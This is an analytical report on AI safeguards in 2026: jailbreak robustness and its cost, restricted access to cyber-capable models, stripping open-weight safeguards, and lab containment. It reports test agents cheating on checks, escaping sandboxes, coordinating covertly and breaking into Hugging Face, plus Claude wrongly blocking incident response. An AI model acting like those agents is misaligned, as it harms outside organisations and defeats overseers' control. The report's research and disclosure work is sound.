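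| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, about 6 percent of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 percent of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from about 2 to 46 percent. But the expert's attacks succeeded in largely the same places as the random ones, so the two developers could have used a cheap automated search to find where their safeguards were weak.

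The two models that held were probably at a disadvantage in the first tests, because FAR.AI ran them at a lower reasoning setting than the other two. FAR.AI's automated judges missed about 24 percent of the successful jailbreaks that people identified in a sample of 600 responses, so the counts for Grok and Gemini may be too low. But missed jailbreaks probably don't explain the zeros for the two models that held. The sample included 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same developers as those two, and FAR.AI's staff counted no successful jailbreaks among them after a second review.

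FAR.AI judged whether answers were detailed and relevant but did not check whether the instructions would work. The counts therefore measure how often safeguards failed, and a jailbroken model might still give an attacker wrong instructions.

Biology was again better protected. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch post, says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked across every domain, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert's attacks had worked on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. If greater capability had made Grok more robust, those domains should have improved too. Targeted work on biology is a more likely explanation, although FAR.AI could not see what SpaceXAI had changed.

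### Why finding nothing gives only a lower bound

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 by dividing what it spent on each random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so for those models it estimated how common working attacks could be and still have been missed.

If a share p of all possible attacks in the pool are universal jailbreaks, the chance that n randomly chosen attacks all fail is

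(1 − p)ⁿ

If one attack in a thousand works, a search that tries 1,000 attacks has a 37 percent chance of finding none that work. If three in a thousand work, the chance falls to 5 percent. After 1,000 failed attacks, FAR.AI can therefore be about 95 percent confident that fewer than three in a thousand work. At a rate of three in a thousand, an attacker would need to try about 333 attacks on average to find one that works. FAR.AI combines this kind of estimate with the cost of testing each attack to get its figure of $14,200.

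The $14,200 figure is a lower bound on the average, which could be far higher, and the pool may contain no universal jailbreak. But a lucky attacker could still pay less than $14,200. If three attacks in a thousand work, about one attacker in ten would find one within 35 tries.

The size of the gap also depends on how the attacker works. FAR.AI estimated costs for a less efficient attacker who tests every attack thoroughly, without a quick check first. Outside biology, this attacker would pay $719 to $954 to break Grok 4.5 and about $1,900 to $6,200 to break Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lower bound for the other two models is $14,200, only a little over twice the highest figure for Gemini. The ranking is the same under every assumption FAR.AI tried, so it is more reliable than the claim of a hundredfold difference.

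The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack in the pool. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately easier than it could be. It leaves out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes approach after each refusal. AISI's automated attack, which was adaptive, got past earlier filters from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

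### When the attacker keeps talking

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of the networking company Cisco tested models against attackers who do adapt. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 commercial models and made nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can respond to refusals. The table shows six of their results.

| Model | Single prompts that succeeded (%) | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded (%) |
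|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |

Cisco used different attacks and older models, but the models from Anthropic and OpenAI again did better than those from Google and the makers of Grok. Single-prompt scores can be badly misleading, however. GPT-5.4 was almost as robust as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but not when the attacker could continue the conversation. Nova 2 Lite did poorly on single prompts, yet it had the lowest rate of successful multi-turn attacks of all 15 models.

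GPT-5.4's greater capability didn't protect it from multi-turn attacks, which succeeded about twice as often against it as against the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. Spending alone doesn't easily explain the difference between the two versions of Grok, which are the same model with reasoning on or off. Turning reasoning on halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. Reasoning takes extra computing for every answer, so part of the cost of this protection recurs each time someone uses the model. It also normally makes a model more capable, so capability and robustness may have improved together in this case.

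Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that developers put around finished products, so their results mainly measure safety training. They also included prompts about subjects such as hate speech and profanity, where developers have less reason to build expensive defences. Gemini 3 Pro's high rate therefore doesn't mean that 73 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon would succeed. Conley and Chang describe their work as a comparison and don't claim to have found the causes of the differences.

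### Large differences within one company

Developers also pay for agents that behave honestly when nobody is attacking them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by passing an automated check without doing the work. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 percent, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

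The size of Google's overall safety budget can't explain a nearly eightfold difference between two of its models. What Google did with each model probably matters more. Models often learn to cheat when training rewards them for passing a check, according to Gray Swan (quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). AISI said in July 2026 that training methods substantially shape this behaviour, after every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*).

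Google's rank also depends on the threat. Gray Swan tested models against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best. Attackers compromised them 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica. A company that leads on one threat and trails on another has probably prioritized them differently, although its methods may also work less well against some threats.

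The tracker also has figures on weapons that are newer than FAR.AI's. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons had a 6.2 percent chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards and a 2.9 percent chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's. For chemical weapons, the figures were 5.7 and 1.4 percent. These gaps are much smaller than the one FAR.AI found, but the tests measure different things. Succeeding on a single request is far less useful to an attacker than having a jailbreak that works on three quarters of requests.

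Models still differ widely when thousands of people attack them. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts to break models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break and failed in 0.3 percent of attempts, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest and failed in 11.4 percent.

Gray Swan has ties to some of the companies it ranks. Anthropic and OpenAI are among its customers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself and controls the findings.

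Other testers support part of Gray Swan's ranking. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that *CheatBench*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, found cheating rates of 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78 percent for Grok. Both rates are higher than Gray Swan's, but Claude again cheated much less than Grok. OpenAI's first place has less support. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 percent of runs, while three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4 to 14.1 percent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Those OpenAI models were older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI may have improved its training since.

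### Does spending explain the gap?

Some spending makes models more robust. When Anthropic added its filters to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and left the model otherwise unchanged, far fewer jailbreak attempts succeeded, so the filters must have caused the drop. It is much harder to say how much of the difference in robustness between companies comes from spending.

Developers don't publish what they spend on safeguards, so outsiders have to infer it. FAR.AI points out that Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI deployed layered defences with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, which gave both companies at least a year to improve them. This shows that both companies persisted, but not how much they spent. SpaceXAI or Google might have spent just as much on defences that worked less well.

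Four models are also too few to separate the effect of spending from other differences between the companies. There are only three ways to divide four models into two pairs, so an irrelevant trait that two of the models share and the other two lack would have a one-in-three chance of matching FAR.AI's results perfectly. Traits that do affect safeguards could match as well. A developer with many users sees more attacks and can learn from them, and one with experienced security staff may get more protection for the same money.

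Some developers may also be more willing to block harmless requests. When FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 in July, Anthropic's filter still blocked almost all questions about biology. FAR.AI didn't measure false refusals, so its ranking doesn't show whether a filter is precise or blocks whole subjects. A competitor that hired more engineers might not get the same result unless it also accepted more false refusals. Knight and colleagues accounted for false refusals by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one. A similar test of the four models would show how much of the gap between them remains at equal rates of false refusal.

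FAR.AI's other work might also affect its comparison. It has helped various developers improve their safeguards by testing models before and after release, according to *Model evaluation*, a page about its research. If Anthropic and OpenAI were among them, they may already have fixed the kinds of weakness that FAR.AI later looked for. They would still have had to make those fixes, but their models might be less robust against testers who look for other weaknesses.

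Developers could help settle whether spending makes safeguards harder to break by telling an outside tester how much they spend on safeguards for each model and each kind of harm, including staff, computing and paid red-teaming. The tester could then compare several releases from one developer, which would avoid many of the differences between companies. If the developer spent more on safeguards against chemical weapons but not on those against cyberattacks, and only the chemical safeguards became harder to break, spending would be the likely cause. It would help even more if the developer let the tester attack the same model with its safeguards added one at a time and record the cost and false refusals at each step.

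An even better test would be for SpaceXAI or Google to adopt the defences FAR.AI recommends. FAR.AI could then repeat its old attacks and add new ones it had kept secret. If both kinds failed, that would strongly support FAR.AI's claim that security is a choice. If only the old attacks failed, the developer would have learned to pass FAR.AI's test without making its model much more robust. The two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July have so far shown only that they resist known attacks, which is a minimum requirement.

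### Attackers can choose the weakest model

One developer's safeguards protect the public less if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose four equally capable models cost $58, $278, $14,200 and $14,200 to break. An attacker who can use any of them needs only $58, even if the two best-protected models become ten times as expensive to break. Making the $58 model as expensive to break as the $278 one would raise the attacker's cost to $278. Making both of those models as expensive to break as the other two would raise it to $14,200.

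FAR.AI's researchers themselves had to find models that would comply. They used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to generate many of their harmful requests, and open-weight models to rate some of those requests because commercial models often refused.

A developer bears the full cost of its safeguards, but some of the attackers it stops move to a competitor with weaker ones, which reduces the developer's incentive to pay the safety tax. The competitor saves money and exposes everyone to the risk. A careful developer may still gain by avoiding lawsuits and winning cautious customers, but neither benefit depends directly on how much it reduces total harm.

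The problem is less severe when the best-protected model is also the most capable, because an attacker who needs help that only this model can give gains little by breaking a weaker one. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can therefore provide time to adapt, even though models with any given ability become cheaper to develop over the years and weakly protected models eventually catch up. It calls this period an adaptation buffer. During it, defenders could put the same abilities to beneficial use and governments could strengthen their rules, but the safeguards would only delay some of the misuse.

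FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is meant to improve the models with the weakest safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date defences so that no known or easily discovered attack from a defined set can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI recommends monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity as well as filtering requests and answers. A company that adopted these defences now would avoid much of the original research cost and pay mainly to build, run and test its own version.

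FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition for selling AI systems to public agencies. They could also use it to decide which models need the most testing, and as a reference point for international coordination. Procurement rules would give a developer a commercial reason to improve its safeguards even if its other customers didn't care about them. A shared requirement would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of paying for safety, since rivals would have to pay too.

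The first version of the standard leaves out adaptive attacks, and a developer could meet it by refusing far too many harmless requests. A government that adopted it would therefore need to limit false refusals and keep changing the attacks used to test models. It would also need a different approach to open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. Until open-weight models catch up, a common standard could help most with dangerous abilities that only developer-hosted models have.

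## Restricting who can use a model

In cybersecurity, a defender and an attacker may send a model the same request, because both want to find the flaw in a program, the defender to fix it and the attacker to exploit it. A filter that checks only the request can't distinguish between them. In 2026, developers increasingly responded by restricting who could send such requests.

The strictest approach is to let only the developer's staff use a model. Customers then can't misuse it, but they don't pay for it either, and the model itself may still pose a danger inside the company. Between April and October 2026, Anthropic used three less strict approaches for its Mythos models: release to selected partners, two versions with different safeguards, and identity checks.

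### From fifty partners to a public version

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source programs. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

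In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

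A week later, Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with key safeguards removed. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but only a limited set of defenders could use Mythos 5. The public therefore waited only nine weeks for a model of this class, but still couldn't use most of its hacking ability. The US government also interrupted access with a suspension soon after the release.

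In August, Anthropic found a way to share more of that ability without giving people direct access to the model. Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code, but they receive only a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because customers have no way to give the model instructions, including requests to write an attack.

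OpenAI similarly gave vetted security researchers access to GPT-5.6 Sol through its Daybreak programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the leading developers as converging on selective access. Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, held back the parameters of GLM-5.3 for only two weeks in August to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

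### What an identity check involves

In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger scheme with three levels of access. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
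| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applicant needs a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images for Anthropic. An organisation needs its registration details and must use multi-factor authentication, which helps stop anyone from using an approved user's stolen password. An organisation applying for Red Team Access also needs background checks on staff and evidence that it does red-team work professionally. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers.

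These checks are easier for a bank to pass than for a new company or a freelance researcher. Individuals can't apply for the level that allows users to write exploits, however skilled they are. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. It assesses every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, which may deter some foreign organisations. It also requires most members to let it keep their data to check for misuse.

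The checks make it harder for a stranger to gain access, and they give an approved user something to lose. But they establish only a person's identity, so an employee of a respectable company who intends to misuse the model could still pass them. Judging the scheme's accuracy would require knowing how many legitimate applicants it rejects and how many malicious ones it accepts.

### How much time restriction buys

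Restricted access can't prevent misuse permanently, but it can give defenders time to prepare, which the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called an "adaptation buffer" in a 2025 essay. In cybersecurity, defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws before attackers get a comparable model. The buffer's length depends mainly on how soon someone releases an open-weight model with similar abilities.

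In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put that gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of seven months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

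The difference between four and seven months could determine whether users install a fix before attackers get a comparable model. Suppose a partner finds a flaw 30 days after getting access and takes another 30 days to confirm and report it. The software's maintainers then need 60 days to write a fix, and users need 30 more to install it, for a total of 150 days. A buffer of seven months, or about 210 days, leaves users two months to spare. If the buffer is only four months, attackers get a comparable model 30 days before users have installed the fix.

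AISI warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview, which had made an unusually large leap in ability. Z.ai released the parameters of GLM-5.3 in late August, a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for known flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On another set of tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 percent, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded. The figures appear in ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, a Japanese report on the tests.

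In early June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but the first open-weight one arrived in less than three.

By then, closed models had improved again. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that the research group Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. In Hacktron's *php2shell*, a security researcher gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a different server. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six, while GLM-5.3 hadn't succeeded after more than 20. Each new restricted model can therefore give defenders a new lead after the previous lead has run out.

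The size of the lead varies in other tests. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5, TechInformed reported. But in tests by the company Vals, an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of hacking tasks, compared with 81 percent for a model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners (The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*). A developer can't choose how long the buffer lasts, because that depends largely on its competitors.

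### Why open-weight safeguards come off cheaply

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. The refusals the model learned in safety training remain, but removing them takes far less work than teaching a model to hack.

Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 using about 2,200 hours of processor time, worth roughly $4,400. According to ITmedia, the altered version refused only 2 to 12 percent of harmful requests on three standard tests. It did as well as the original on science and lost only a few percent on some tests of hacking ability. One person can do this work and share the altered model, so other attackers may pay nothing for it.

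Attackers may not need to alter the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, with the lowest rate on the original model and the highest on an altered version. The same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their finding is consistent with independent tests by AISI, in which the safeguards of other open-weight models offered almost no resistance.

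A developer could instead prevent an open-weight model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models given safeguards after initial training, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

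This protection works even when an attacker has the parameters, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. They were also small, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary science. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, the lighter version of Z.ai's model, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

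Filtering should be less useful against hacking than in biology. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skills to its general ability to write code and reason, and a developer can't filter out the material that teaches those abilities without ruining the model for programming. In biology, more of the danger may lie in specific facts that ordinary users never need, though vaccine researchers would need some of them.

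### What defenders fixed in time

The buffer reduces harm only if defenders use it to fix flaws. By 22 May, about 50 of Glasswing's partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated as serious, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. One partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

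Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, improved much more slowly. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects and estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers by the same date. The maintainers had fixed 75 of them, or 14 percent. Anthropic expected many more fixes because most of the reports were recent, and it thought it had missed some unannounced fixes. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

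Bruce Schneier, a security expert, complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic hadn't released enough detail for outsiders to check its claims. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck went through Anthropic's public list of findings just under five months into the programme. He reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the list marked 202 of Anthropic's 26,153 findings as fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 fixed. By either count, fewer than 2 percent of the findings had a recorded fix at about the time GLM-5.3 became available.

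That percentage makes the programme look worse than it was, because many of the findings were minor or unconfirmed, and the list doesn't include everything partners fixed in their own products. But Anthropic's totals may also overstate how serious the findings were. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way.

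Business customers also used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic thinks this went faster mainly because companies were repairing their own code. A shortage of people to check and repair software may therefore have limited the buffer's benefit more than the shortage of access to Mythos did.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who may find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new and then use it against anyone who hasn't installed the update. Epoch AI tested this with GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model broke into all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each, after preparation that cost more than $100,000. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw,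 which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed. To benefit from the buffer, defenders therefore have to write fixes and get them to users quickly. Firefox and Chrome now both release updates every week.

### Did restriction prevent attacks?

Nobody has measured how many attacks were prevented by restricting access. The number of flaws that partners fixed can't show this, because attackers might never have found or used most of them.

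Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from the start. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of unusual harm. After a wave of serious software flaws became public, he wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He thought "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive changes the software industry would have to make.

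GLM-5.3's record is weak evidence about what would have happened in April. By the time the model came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months, and Mozilla and others had fixed some of the flaws that attackers might have used. If little harm followed, this head start may have worked, or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared.

The php2shell flaws raise the same difficulty. A researcher in OpenAI's Daybreak programme found them in PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and worked with its maintainers on a fix. Many sites remained unpatched, yet several days later there was no convincing public evidence of large-scale break-ins. Hacktron suggests that attackers lacked models good enough to adapt the exploit to each site, which would be a success for restricted access. But it also suggests that attackers may have held back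 because stolen data is often hard to sell and they fear prison. It didn't test how much each factor mattered.

Researchers could learn more by taking the flaws that Mythos Preview found before August and comparing attacks on the ones maintainers had fixed with attacks on the ones they hadn't. They would need to adjust for how well each project is run, because well-run projects fix flaws sooner and also have better defenses of other kinds. The comparison would measure the value of the fixes, but not how many of them depended on keeping the model from the public.

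### Who pays for restriction

A developer that restricts a model loses sales to everyone it turns away. Anthropic also spent money to help those it let in. Besides the $100 million in credits for Glasswing, it gave $4 million to open-source security groups and later set up a fund with another $35 million in credits. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, since it pays only for the computing that customers use. The lost sales are harder to estimate, because some customers who couldn't get Mythos bought Opus or Fable instead.

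Restricting a model also disadvantages defenders who can't use it. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations were then in Glasswing or about to join, roughly one in a thousand even if only 200,000 needed the tools. Axios pointed out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security company with access can find flaws that equally skilled competitors can't.

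Restrictions can hinder legitimate users most in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company's staff tried to use Claude to investigate. Claude's safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff turned to open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A two-day approval process would be too slow for a company under attack, unless the company had applied beforehand.

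More than 70 companies made a broader version of this argument in a July letter that urged governments not to ban open-weight models. They wrote that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the letter, although all three already had access to Mythos Preview through Glasswing. Smaller defenders depend more on open-weight models, which they can run privately and often cheaply. In AISI's network test, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers pay the same prices and, unlike defenders, don't have to wait for anyone to install a fix.

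## Monitoring and containing models inside the laboratories

A model that no customer can use may still do damage while its developer is training or testing it. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked, or tried to attack, real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The agents were trying to solve practice exercises, and nobody had told them to attack real organisations.

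In all of these tests, the testers had switched off the filters that block help with hacking. A developer needs to know what a model can do before deciding how to protect the released version, and a test with the filters on would partly measure the filters. As a result, a new model runs with the fewest safeguards when its developer knows least about it, so the developer depends heavily on containment and monitoring at that stage.

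### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must build a working attack on flawed software. Most of the problems came from a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and agents with different tasks weren't supposed to communicate.

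These limits had been failing since May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Agents in training runs had begun leaving messages for one another, and some had reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this late that month. On 27 June, a security tool flagged activity that responders traced to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

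Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were involved until 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

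Impossible tasks contributed a great deal. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents rarely gave up, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked.

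METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and METR found that about 700 joined the attack. Their effort was pointless because OpenAI's scoring system didn't check how they had obtained their answers.

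The investigation concentrated on a single week, and the investigators couldn't query the research model behind most of the activity. Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong objected that OpenAI could redact the findings. The investigators had already said, in a statement that the blog beSpacific (2026) reposted, that apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had so much material that they relied on OpenAI's models to read it, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. In at least one case, the model's summary didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious.

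The table shows which safeguards OpenAI had in place. Its last three rows are based on tests that OpenAI ran afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

| Safeguard | During the July tests | Result, or OpenAI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes without direct internet access | In place | Failed because of previously unknown software flaws |
| Separation between agents | In place | Failed, and about 1,200 agents used the message board |
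| General security monitoring | In place | Raised an alert on 19 July, after the break-in |
| Filters against cyberattacks | Switched off | Would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe |
| Instructions and software used in customer products | Not used | Can cut attacks on outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold |
| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | Not used | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |

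OpenAI had to switch off the filters because the ExploitGym test consists of the kind of work they are meant to block. But it could have monitored the agents' reasoning without spoiling the test.

### What the response cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) lists work that the company paused or restricted. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller ones. It also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research clusters, then decided case by case which work could resume. Many projects involving Astra, its next model, were still waiting in mid-August. OpenAI moved safety research to the new systems first, which suggests that the stoppage had delayed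 some safety research too.

The two-week training pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company said the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had also found that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, which had no part in the break-in, and its safety framework called for a pause at that level. OpenAI might therefore have faced some of these costs even if its agents had never left their sandboxes.

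Much of the safety tax here is what Leike calls a time-to-deployment tax. If a developer releases a major model every six months, a two-week pause takes up about a thirteenth of the cycle. The loss of computing may be smaller, because the developer can use the idle processors for other work. OpenAI has published no total, though it described the cost and delays as great. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also slowing Astra's release. OpenAI released Astra to the public later that year, so the delay lasted a few months at most.

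Anthropic also gave up or delayed work, in some cases before the incidents. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model started gaming its rewards. In April, it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks it uses to train models, for about a month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company found faults in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

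After the summer's disclosures, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, along with outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. But when OpenAI announced its own pause in August, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Both companies stopped some work and continued the rest, so the word "pause" does little to show which of them gave up more.

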